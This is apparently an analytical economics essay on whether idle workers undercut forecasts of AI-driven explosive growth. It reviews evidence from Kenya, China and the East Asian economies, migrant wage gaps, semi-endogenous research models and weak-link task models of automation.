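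Walker and colleagues also built a model of the local economy from these data. It predicts a multiplier of 1.5 for the cash transfers, below the measured 2.5 but well within that estimate's margin of error. The predicted multiplier is smaller for larger transfers and in places that resemble cities, because busy firms raise prices when demand grows.

Kim and VanVuren offer openness as a competing explanation for the stable prices. If shops can bring in goods from elsewhere, extra spending need not raise prices even when no local workers are idle. Openness explains the stable prices better than it explains the rise in local incomes. Egger and colleagues estimate that at most a fifth of local spending went on goods from outside the area.

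These businesses lacked customers, so another worker, human or AI, would have added very little to their output. Better links to customers might help more. Walker and colleagues suggest that sellers would spend less time waiting if they could coordinate online.

### Fast growth from the same starting point

Several Asian economies also began with large numbers of poorly used workers, and they grew faster than any economies before them. Growth accounting is the usual way to find out why. With the production function used so far, it splits growth like this:

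growth of output = growth of total factor productivity + 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labor

Researchers measure output, capital and labor, and whatever the inputs do not explain counts as productivity.

In *The tyranny of numbers*, Young (1995) applied the method to Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, where output per person had grown by 6 to 7 percent a year for two and a half decades. More of the population went to work, and workers were better educated. Except in Hong Kong, the share of output invested doubled, tripled or quadrupled, and employment outside farming grew one and a half to two times as fast as the working population. After subtracting the effects of these changes, Young found that productivity growth was ordinary by the standards of rich countries and Latin America. To illustrate with round numbers, if capital grows by 12 percent a year and labor,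 including education, by 5 percent, output grows by 7.8 percent even if production methods don't improve.

Output rose rapidly when these economies moved people out of farming and gave them machines, which is evidence against the view that plentiful labor adds little. But growth accounting cannot prove that the workers caused this growth, because it assumes that labor adds to output in proportion to its share of income.

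In 1978 China's income per person was a fortieth of the American level and a tenth of Brazil's, according to Zhu (2012), *Understanding China's Growth*. Over the next three decades or so, it grew by more than 8 percent a year and caught up with Brazil's. According to New America's *The Future of Chinese Growth* (2011), China's total output grew by nearly 10 percent a year from 1980 to 2010, faster than in any other country. The growth came mainly in three bursts of five or six years, each with a surge in investment.

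*Recent Productivity Trends in China* (2024) puts productivity growth at 3.0 percent a year from 1980 to 2009, or 40 percent of the growth in output per worker. Output per worker therefore grew by about 7.5 percent a year, and the other 4.5 points came mostly from more machines and better education. Growth in the number of workers added roughly two points to the growth of total output. Cai and Lu (2015) divide total growth similarly, attributing nearly half to capital and about a third to productivity.

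These shares understate the role of better methods, because better methods raise output, and people invest part of the extra output in machines. If capital grows only as fast as output, a 3.0 percent rise in productivity supports 5 percent growth in output per worker (3.0 / 0.6). On that accounting, better methods explain two thirds of the growth rather than 40 percent. Both calculations use the same data, but the second better shows what would have happened without the improvement in methods, because investment would have slowed too.

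These accounts have no separate entry for reallocation, the movement of people into more productive work. It appears partly as productivity and partly as capital, since a farmer who becomes a welder needs equipment. Suppose nonfarm workers produce four times as much as farmers and the workforce is split evenly between the two. Moving 1 percent of all workers each year then raises output by 1.2 percent a year, a useful but minor part of 10 percent growth. CEPAR's *What explains China's economic slowdown?* reports productivity growth of 4.5 percent a year from 1990 to 2007 and attributes part of it to workers leaving farms and part to capital moving from state companies to more productive private ones.

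Economists still disagree about how much of China's growth came from inputs and how much from productivity. Loren Brandt and Xiaodong Zhu report that most studies give the two nearly equal roles, but that a 2003 article by Young found only modest productivity growth outside farming in the first two decades of reform.

Lewis's model does not fit this history closely. If a huge surplus of labor had held wages down while profits grew, the share of income going to capital should have risen. Gollin points out that Young found roughly constant shares in China from 1978 to 1997 and in the four smaller economies from 1960 to 1990. *Neoclassical China* matches growth in China and its neighbors reasonably well with a standard growth model that has no surplus labor, once the model includes their measured productivity relative to the United States. Plentiful workers made fast growth possible, but that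 growth also required investment and methods copied from richer countries.

China's growth of 10 percent a year is a useful benchmark for forecasts of AI-driven growth. It required hundreds of millions of people who could move into better work, decades of existing technology to copy, and very high investment. Growth of 30 percent a year would require far more investment, unless AI workers could produce much more with each machine.

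China's boom also slowed as its sources ran down. Cai and Lu estimated that the growth rate China could sustain would fall to 7.5 percent in 2011–2015 as its demographic advantage faded, and *Neoclassical China* predicts that American growth will overtake Chinese growth by 2034. AI workers would remove the demographic limit. But an economy that already uses the best available methods would have to invent better ones, because it has none to copy.

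### The same worker in a richer place

Workers in poor countries may produce little because of their own skills or because of their surroundings. Migration helps to separate the two. *The Place Premium* (2008), by Michael Clemens, Claudio Montenegro and Lant Pritchett, compared immigrants in the United States with people who had stayed in 42 home countries, matching them by country of birth, education, age and sex. After adjustment for price differences, the immigrants typically earned several times as much. Some of the gap could reflect unusually able or ambitious people choosing to migrate, but the paper's evidence suggested that this effect was usually modest.

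A cook who moves from Port-au-Prince to Miami keeps the same skills and training, but the kitchen, the electricity supply, the employer, the courts that enforce contracts and the customers' incomes all change. More equipment explains only part of the difference in output. In the production function, ten times as many machines per worker raises output per worker by a factor of 2.5. Where the gap between countries is larger than that, something in the surroundings other than equipment must also contribute.

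The shortfall is largest in farming. Gollin reports that farm workers in countries near the top of the world income distribution produce about 45 times as much as those in countries near the bottom, while the ratio for all other workers is about four. Offices, factories and shops in poor countries therefore give workers surroundings much closer to those in rich countries than villages do.

### Where would AI workers raise output?

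One reading of all this is that labor does not limit output where capital, institutions or customers are missing. That fits the evidence from Odisha in the lean months and from the Kenyan market stalls, where extra workers would have had little to do. If so, AI workers would add little in such places, at least as a source of labor. Price is another obstacle. Employees in the Kenyan study area earned about 70 cents an hour, adjusted for local prices, whereas the hour-long programming task in Epoch AI's estimate would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. Few employers would pay for an AI to do what a local worker will do for less. AI could still raise productivity, rather than add labor, by supplying something the area lacks, such as agricultural advice or a way for sellers to find customers.

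On the other reading, the labor-bottleneck premise applies only to economies at the technological frontier, which already have the equipment, firms and institutions that make a worker productive. The migrant wage gap supports this reading, because the same person is worth far more to employers in those economies. AI workers would also have an advantage over an unemployed man in Odisha, because they could work in frontier economies and he cannot easily move to one. If this reading is right, AI workers would raise output first in rich countries and in the modern firms of poor ones.

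The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. Slow growth in countries with many idle workers does not show that AI labor would be useless in the United States, because the idle workers lacked things that American firms have. But the second reading defends the premise only while those things grow as fast as the number of AI workers. American kitchens, courts and customers exist in proportion to today's workforce. China and its neighbors show that a country can expand these things by something like 10 percent a year for a generation, but no country has yet expanded them by 30 percent a year.

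The first reading also matters for forecasts of explosive growth, because they are about world output. Suppose the economies that can use AI workers well produce half of the world's output and the rest grow by 5 percent a year. For world output to grow by 30 percent in the first year, the first group would have to grow by 55 percent. But after five years at those rates, the first group would produce about seven eighths of the world's output and would need to grow by only about 34 percent a year to keep world growth at 30 percent.

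## Does long-run growth depend on the number of workers or the number of researchers?

Once a country has no better methods left to copy, its growth depends on how many people are looking for new ideas and how much they find. The most dramatic forecasts of AI-driven growth involve AI speeding up that research, and few idle people could do it.

### From researchers to growth

A million workers with a computer each need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program once somebody has written it. People can share an idea without using it up, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas but on the number of machines per person. The economist Charles Jones's *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) builds a growth model on this property, and his *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) gives a simple version. In that version, A is the stock of ideas,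 which economists usually measure by total factor productivity, and R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers.

1. Each year researchers add δ × R^λ × A^φ to the stock of ideas, where δ is a constant. If teams sometimes duplicate each other's discoveries, doubling the researchers less than doubles the discoveries, and λ is below 1. If past discoveries help researchers make new ones, φ is positive. If the easy discoveries have gone, φ is negative.
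2. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas: g = δ × R^λ / A^(1−φ).
3. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If research effort grows by n percent a year, the top grows by λn percent and the bottom by (1−φ)g percent.
4. Setting the two equal gives g = λn / (1−φ).

Economists often write 1−φ as β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ at 1 and β at 3, ideas grow by 1 percent a year when research effort grows by 3 percent a year. If the number of researchers then stopped rising, growth in ideas would fall to half a percent a year after 33 years and a quarter of a percent a year after a century.

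Long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. The number of workers matters only indirectly. Jones assumes that a fixed share of the population does research, so research effort cannot outgrow the population forever.

Hiring idle people to make goods doesn't change the path of the stock of ideas. Turning some of them into researchers shifts that path upward, but the long-run growth rate is still λn/β.

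### What 10 percent more researchers would add

The size of that upward shift depends on λ/β. On a steady path the stock of ideas is proportional to R^(λ/β), so having 10 percent more researchers multiplies it by 1.1^(λ/β).

The best-known estimate of β comes from the study by Bloom, Jones and colleagues that Erdil and Besiroglu used. Its 2017 working-paper version, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measures US research effort by dividing spending on research, software and other intellectual property by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. This number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has, if anything, fallen, so research productivity (productivity growth per researcher) is 41 times lower.

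With λ at 1, β is the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1 percent rise in the economy's productivity. Research productivity falls by 5.3 percent a year and the economy's productivity rises by about 1.6 percent, so β is 3.4. β is 3.1 in the version published in 2020, and its inverse is the 0.32 in Erdil and Besiroglu's loop. Ten percent more researchers would therefore raise the stock of ideas by 2.8 percent on the earlier estimate and 3.1 percent on the later one. Setting λ at 0.75 hardly changes these results, because the estimate of β falls too.

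The gain arrives slowly. If ideas were growing by 1 percent a year, 10 percent more researchers would immediately raise that to 1.1 percent. Further ideas would get harder to find as new ones accumulated, and by Jones's formula half of the extra 0.1 percentage point would be gone after about 22 years. Higher productivity would meanwhile lead to investment in more machines, and output per person would end up about 5 percent higher.

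Individual fields differ widely from the average. Bloom and colleagues find a β of 0.2 for the density of computer chips and, on one measure, 7.2 for corn yields. Ten percent more researchers would eventually raise chip density by about 60 percent but corn yields by little more than 1 percent. Yet doubling chip density every two years now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, because chips have improved so fast, at 35 percent a year, that even a small increase in difficulty per step adds up.

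Employing nearly all idle Americans would raise employment by 8 percent, on the generous estimate given earlier. If they were as likely to do research as people already in work, research effort would also rise by 8 percent, and the stock of ideas would end up 2.5 percent higher. That would be a useful addition to the 8 percent of output they would produce in ordinary jobs, but it would happen only once, over decades.

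By contrast, if AI let research effort grow by 30 percent every year, ideas would eventually grow by almost 10 percent a year at the same ratio of 0.32. But idea growth would take about eight years to get halfway from 1 percent to that rate.

### Level effects can last for decades

A level effect can still account for most growth over a lifetime. Jones makes this point by breaking down the 2 percent annual growth in US income per person since 1950.

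| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More years of education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| A larger share of the workforce in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth, which supplies more researchers | 0.3 |

Only the last source can continue forever. The other four, which account for more than 80 percent of growth, must end, because the share of people who work or do research can't exceed 100 percent and years of schooling can't rise forever. Jones calls the calculation "back of the envelope". The split between the last two lines in particular depends on an assumed λ/β of one third and a guess at how fast research effort has grown.

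The second line shows the closest American precedent for putting large numbers of people without paid jobs to work. Employment rose from about 55 to 62 percent of the population, mainly because women took jobs. This was a bigger change than employing today's idle Americans would be, and it added 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over more than half a century.

Better training for researchers would also be a level effect. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, giving every researcher 20 years of it raises their productivity once, but later generations with the same education gain nothing further from it. Sustained growth would require each generation to learn faster in proportion to what its parents knew, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of that. AI systems may be an exception, because each version can be more capable than the last without starting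 again from birth as people do.

### Are idle people a hidden reserve of researchers?

Research employs a small fraction of the workforce, so a small number of recruits could expand it greatly. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of American workers do research. If all 13 million idle people joined them, research effort would rise ninefold and, with an elasticity of 0.32, the stock of ideas would eventually double.

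The arithmetic works only if any nine people can replace nine researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the same problem in models of AI research. Its benchmark model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. Many idle people also lack the education that research requires.

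There is better evidence of a reserve among people who have jobs. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010, according to Jones (2023), a lecture also titled *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst, Jones and Peter Klenow estimated in 2019 that declining discrimination against women and Black Americans accounted for 20 percent of the growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. It accounted for 40 percent of the growth in output per person, which also counts the gain from people who would otherwise have had no paid job.

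One of Jones's examples is Sandra Day O'Connor, who graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952 and whose only job offer from a private firm was as a legal secretary. She later became a Supreme Court justice. If she had taken the secretary's job, she would have counted as fully employed in official statistics.

Alex Bell and colleagues found in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019) that children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes, and that childhood test scores explained little of the gap. If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the rate of white men from well-off families, the United States would have four times as many inventors.

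With an exponent of 0.32, quadrupling research effort would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 56 percent. That is an upper estimate, since some of the missing inventors would probably make smaller discoveries than the people who did become inventors. If the stock of ideas were growing by 1 percent a year, its growth would jump to 4 percent and, by Jones's figures, fall halfway back to 1 percent after seven years. In practice the change would be slower and smoother, because the new inventors would first have to grow up.

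The reserve of potential researchers is probably larger in poor countries. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, in *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), found that International Mathematical Olympiad contestants from low-income countries went on to publish about a third fewer mathematics papers than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Since ideas spread across borders, this lost research reduces growth in other countries too.

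These findings are the strongest evidence for the idle-worker objection as it applies to research, since they show that the world has far more potential researchers than it uses. But they also support the models. If talent is so scarce that excluding part of the population measurably lowers output, research effort does limit growth. The main barriers keeping these people out of research have been discrimination and a lack of schooling and exposure to inventors, and few of those apply to an AI system.

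### Researchers have multiplied and growth has not

Bloom and colleagues found that research effort has risen 23-fold while growth has stayed flat, so a sceptic of the models can fairly ask why AI researchers would raise growth.

This result rules out one family of models. The first idea-based growth models, from around 1990, set φ equal to 1, which makes β zero. The growth rate is then proportional to the number of researchers, so a 23-fold increase in researchers should have raised the growth rate 23-fold. Even a one-time increase in researchers would raise growth permanently. Jones rejected these models in 1995 because they didn't fit data from industrialized countries.

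Semi-endogenous models fit the historical record because, in them, a rising number of researchers keeps growth from collapsing. If these models are right, steady growth needs ever more researchers, and AI could supply them more easily than population growth can.

Schumpeterian models explain the record differently. In papers such as Alwyn Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998), research can improve existing products or create new ones, and growth depends on the number of researchers per product. Suppose 100 researchers work on 10 products and improve each by 2 percent a year. If the population doubles, and the numbers of researchers and products double with it, each product still has 10 researchers and still improves by 2 percent a year. Growth therefore stays the same as the number of researchers rises, even though ideas are no harder to find.

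The Foundation for American Innovation's critique uses this reasoning against explosive growth. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it makes more pizza, but people eventually want hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza don't necessarily help make those. On this view, increasing returns in one business disappear in the economy as a whole.

This result holds only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population, as Jones (1998) shows in *Growth*. If doubling the population raised the number of products only to 15, each would have 13 researchers and growth would rise to 2.7 percent, and it would keep rising as the population grew. If the number of products rose to 30, each would have fewer than 7 researchers, and growth from improving products would fade toward zero. The remaining growth would depend on population growth, as in the semi-endogenous models.

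A Schumpeterian model would not necessarily rule out an acceleration from AI either. In Jones's version, the number of products depends on the number of people. AI would add researchers without adding people, so the number of researchers per product would rise, and ten times as many researchers per product would mean ten times the growth. Growth would stay the same only if AI created new products as fast as it created researchers.

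Bloom and colleagues designed their case studies to test the Schumpeterian explanation, which predicts that research productivity stays constant within a product line. It fell for computer chips and for most measures of crop yields and medical research. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they studied, by an average of about 10 percent a year. They acknowledge that if all the extra researchers went into improving old products, the number inventing new products might have stayed constant, and their productivity with it. But they think this unlikely, because no existing model explains why that number would stay fixed as the population grows.

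The Foundation for American Innovation also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity rises each year by a roughly constant amount, not a constant percentage. In 130 years of US data, he finds one change in that amount, around 1930, after electricity had spread. If this pattern continues, AI would raise the yearly amount, and the growth rate would jump and then gradually fall. The pattern is hard to reconcile with a 23-fold rise in research effort unless ideas are getting harder to find at an increasing rate, or organized research has contributed less to productivity than economists assume.

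### Does the limit lie in using ideas?

The newest challenge, Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, attributes slower growth to something other than unproductive researchers. It relies on work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who examined more than four decades of data on US firms' research spending, patents and growth. They found that firms now get, if anything, more patented ideas for each dollar of research, and that an additional idea adds about as much to a firm's growth as it used to. But all firms, with or without new ideas, grow more slowly than before.

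The Economic Innovation Group concludes that millions of AI researchers might not produce a boom, because something other than a shortage of ideas is holding firms back. Its suggested causes are the slower spread of ideas from leading firms to others, protection for large incumbents, and slower growth in the labor supply, which other research has linked to a decline in new businesses.

This is a gap in the semi-endogenous account, which attributes the whole slowdown in research productivity to ideas becoming harder to find. But if the link from ideas to firm growth has held steady, more ideas should still raise growth from whatever level the drag has brought it to. Measuring ideas by their effect on firms also has a weakness, because a firm with a better product may grow by taking customers from its rivals. Each firm's return to ideas could then stay constant while the economy's return fell.

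The third suggested cause also supports the labor-bottleneck models. If the labor force grows slowly, fewer people start businesses and fewer are free to join them.

### When AI does the research

If software can do research, the number of researchers no longer depends on the population, and feedback loops become possible. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this feedback to a semi-endogenous model with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better software, for example, helps engineers design chips. The model has a technological loop, in which better technology makes research more productive across the sectors, and an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas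 to get harder to find.

A simplified one-sector version shows how the condition works. Suppose AI does all software research, so doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run.

1. If doubling research effort improves the software by only 0.32 of a doubling, the economy-wide figure, each round of improvement is a third as large as the last. One initial doubling ends up as about 1.5 doublings, and the process fades.
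2. If the software improves by 0.7 of a doubling, the rounds still shrink, but they add up to 3.3 doublings, or ten times the original research effort.
3. If the economic loop returns another 0.4, because higher output buys more chips, each doubling leads to 1.1 more. Every round is larger than the last, and growth accelerates.

The 0.7 and 0.4 are invented to illustrate why neither loop has to be explosive on its own, and why the answer depends heavily on whether software resembles chips, which have a β of 0.2, or corn.

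In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity, a date at which growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. As with Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the infinity is not a literal forecast. The useful result is that growth takes off with little automation outside software. The condition for this takeoff depends on how strongly research responds to more research effort, not on the number of idle people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two of the relevant quantities as still to be measured: the strength of the loops once economic feedback is included, and the return to research when growth is not steady.

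*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar condition and adds that if companies learn from each other's improvements, AI research as a whole can accelerate even when no single company's research would on its own. The acceleration can later end as research gets harder.

Some research tasks will resist automation for longer than others. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation spreads quickly enough. A model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) helps to show why speed matters. In this model, a laboratory with a fixed budget needs many kinds of complementary tasks. Suppose their elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and AI does some of them perfectly and at no cost.

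| Share of research tasks AI does | Maximum gain in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 75% | 16 times |
| 90% | 100 times |

Better AI cannot lift progress above the maximum in each row, but a laboratory moves down the table as AI takes over more of its tasks. If automation stalls at half of research tasks, the economy therefore gets one large level effect, while if automation keeps spreading, growth can keep accelerating. Benjamin Jones also shows that the gain from slightly better AI at its present tasks depends on AI's share of research spending. If AI accounts for 10 percent of a laboratory's budget, making it 1 percent better speeds up progress by 0.1 percent.

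Computing power could be another bottleneck, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. An AI researcher waiting for chips is like a worker waiting for a machine. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests this with data from leading AI laboratories and gets opposite results depending on how it measures computing power. When it counts computing power directly, researchers and chips are substitutes, so more AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips. When it adjusts for experiments growing along with the best models, the two are complements, and the feedback loop of AI improving AI would stall without more chips.

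### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with enough chips, a very large number of researchers may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The λ in the growth equation allows for some duplication but still implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) argues that this cannot be right. A second identical factory doubles robot output, but a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same thing as the first. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test each improvement before starting on the next.

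Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, describes two causes. First, some steps have to wait for earlier ones. If a ten-week project includes a four-week training run that can't be divided, even unlimited researchers would need at least four weeks to finish it. Second, researchers have to coordinate so that they choose different problems and learn from each other's results. AI researchers have an advantage over people here because they can start with the same knowledge and share everything they produce, but they also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

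In Trammell's model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current tools allow people and machines to divide up and recombine. Trammell calls the second quantity parallelization technology. Examples include software that coordinates teams of AI agents and simulators that let engineers test many factory layouts at once. The outcome then depends on how fast these tools improve.

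- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models are right and growth can explode.
- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, AI raises the growth rate without making it accelerate forever.

Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit on growth, which fits the evidence on missing inventors. If Trammell is right, we can learn little from historical data about what happens when researchers are plentiful. The 0.32 comes from a century in which research effort grew by about 4 percent a year, but the models of AI-driven growth apply it to research effort that may double in months.

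Hardly anyone has measured how far AI research can run in parallel. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, with the same deadline. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would be the limit for that problem, and researchers could then measure how much the limit rises with better coordination tools.

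## Could idle workers do the tasks that AI cannot?

If AI takes over many tasks but not all, output depends on how much of the remaining work gets done. Displaced workers could do some of that work, so growth depends partly on how many of them can switch to it and how quickly.

### Why improving one task stops helping

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that activities with fast-growing productivity, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while activities with slow-growing productivity, including many services, take a larger share. Farming is now only 1 or 2 percent of the US economy, even though farms have become far more productive, because people spend most of the savings from cheaper food on other things. Further progress in farming therefore adds little to growth. Cowen appeals to this Baumol effect, which slows growth in the whole economy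 as the slow activities take a larger share.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model an economy in which production requires many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so plenty of one task cannot make up for too little of another. The tasks that people still do are weak links, which limit output however well machines do everything else.

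Suppose an economy has two tasks, A and B, and its output is their harmonic mean, 2 / (1/A + 1/B), which means the elasticity of substitution between them is one half. Fifty workers do each task and each worker produces one unit, so output is 50. AI then improves task A while the same 50 people keep doing task B.

| Units of the first task | Output | Share of spending on the first task |
|---|---|---|
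| 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 500 | 91 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 99 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0% |

The first tenfold improvement raises output by 82 percent and the second by 9 percent. Output can never pass 100, which is double its starting level.

The limit depends only on the share of spending that went to the task before AI improved it. Call that share s.

1. With an elasticity of one half, 1/Y is a sum of terms, one for each task, and each term gets smaller as people or machines do more of the task.
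2. If firms pay for each task what it adds to output, a task's share of spending equals its term's share of the sum.
3. When AI makes a task free and unlimited, its term falls to zero, so 1/Y falls to (1 − s) of its old value.
4. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making a task with a 2 percent share free raises output by about 2 percent, and making tasks with a combined 90 percent share free raises it tenfold. For any elasticity σ below 1, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is the combined share of the tasks made free. At σ = 0.3, making tasks with a 90 percent share free raises output only 2.7-fold.

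### Idle people and a shortage of labor at once

The calculation leaves out the 50 people who used to do the first task. Output is 100 if they stay idle and 200 if they all move to the second task, which would then have 100 workers.

In the first case half the workforce is idle, yet only a shortage of labor limits output. One more person on the second task would add 2 units, up from half a unit before AI. Idle people and a labor bottleneck can therefore coexist, as in Clancy's thought experiment about inventing technology. Here, because of the idleness, the economy produces only half of what it could.

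Moving workers to the remaining tasks matters just as much in larger examples. Erdil and Besiroglu's 100-fold gain from automating 90 percent of tasks matches this formula at an elasticity of one half. Making the automated tasks free raises output tenfold, and moving all workers into the remaining tenth of the work raises it tenfold again. If the displaced workers stayed idle, only the first tenfold gain would happen. Over 17 years, average growth would then be about 14 percent a year instead of 31.

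Aghion and colleagues show that the same mechanism can produce steady growth if each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks people still do. Labor then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, but workers can keep earning about two thirds of income because those tasks are essential and expensive. At an elasticity of one half, automating 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives long-run growth of 4 percent. Half of that growth comes from displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks, so if they all stayed idle, growth would be 2 percent.

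### What automation has done so far

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how strongly weak links have limited growth. They applied growth accounting to tasks instead of total capital and labor. In their model, a machine or a person can do each task, firms choose whichever is cheaper, and both machines and people improve over time. Their data cover US private business from 1950 to 2023 and five separate industries, including computers and farming.

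Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

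Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. People's own improvement was close to zero after subtracting the effect of better education. Most of the gain from automation therefore comes after a machine takes over a task, because the machine costs as much as the worker at the moment of the switch but then keeps improving. If firms had kept their 1950 division of tasks between people and machines, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth.

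These numbers depend heavily on the history the AI tool supplied. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate of automation, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their results have also changed between drafts. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, reports that automation accounts for around half of past growth.

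Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity between tasks of 0.3, and they have two reasons for choosing a low number. First, estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor are mostly below 1, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still because the usual estimates include firms shifting tasks from people to machines. Second, the share of income that goes to computers rose to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. A low elasticity predicts that an input's share of income will fall as the input becomes much more plentiful. Demirer and colleagues fitted a similar elasticity, 0.25, to programmers using autocomplete. None of this evidence measures how substitutable tasks would be once AI did most of them, which is the situation the forecasts describe.

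### Free thinking, with and without retraining

Jones and Tonetti then calculate that output would rise by just under 19 percent if AI did all cognitive work at no cost. They assume an elasticity of 0.3 and count cognitive work as half of labor income, or a third of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from a later article by Charles Jones, in which cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs and the gain is still only 19 percent. The formula gives the same result if the elasticity is 0.2.

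Both results assume nothing else changes, so the former cognitive workers produce nothing. The next table relaxes that assumption for the case where cognitive work is a third of GDP. It assumes everyone earns the same, so cognitive workers are half the workforce and moving them to other tasks doubles the labor available there. In the last two columns, people can invest until the economy has as many machines per unit of output as before.

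| Elasticity between tasks | Workers idle, machines fixed | Workers move, machines fixed | Workers idle, machines adjust | Workers move, machines adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 30% | 19% | 138% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 48% | 35% | 169% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 300% |

At 0.3, the gain is almost nine times as large when workers move and machines adjust as when neither happens. Once machines have adjusted, idleness cuts output to exactly half of what is possible in every row, as in the two-task economy. The small gains that economists quote for cognitive automation therefore depend partly on workers staying idle. These estimates are reasonable for the first few years, when few people have retrained and few new machines are in place, but they understate what the same AI could do over decades.

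### Simulated growth paths

The second half of Jones and Tonetti's paper models a feedback loop in which discoveries improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for research that leads to more discoveries. They use two versions of the model to simulate the future.

In the first version, machines improve at the rate they have improved across private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth.

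In the second version, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. This version starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual US rate, so it describes a sudden break with the present. Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show newer simulations in which growth in the fast version reaches 13 percent by 2040.

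Even in the fast version, explosive growth therefore comes after 2040, because a shrinking set of tasks still needs people. If 3 percent of tasks always need them, growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the slow version, those tasks make no visible difference for 75 years, so we might not be able to tell from the next few decades whether any task is permanently beyond machines.

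The slow version is also close to a tipping point. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of the total feedback from ideas to automation and back, and growth accelerates without limit when this measure exceeds 1. It is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one, where growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, a small error in the historical data could mean that growth explodes instead. Either outcome would take more than a century to arrive.

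In both versions, every worker who loses a task starts on another one immediately. Slow retraining would delay the acceleration further.

### Replies to the weak-links forecast

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) replied to an earlier draft of the paper, arguing that its model contains nothing specific to AI. For example, the model leaves out directed innovation, because each discovery improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions. In a real economy, the price of a bottleneck task rises, which gives inventors a strong reason to work on it. In the two-task economy, all spending ends up on the second task, so nobody would pay for further improvements to the first.

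Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up AI research. The model of Davidson and colleagues does include this loop. Coey suggests adding digital workers as an input that investment can expand. This would help only with the tasks digital workers can do, so human weak links would remain unless digital workers could do every task.

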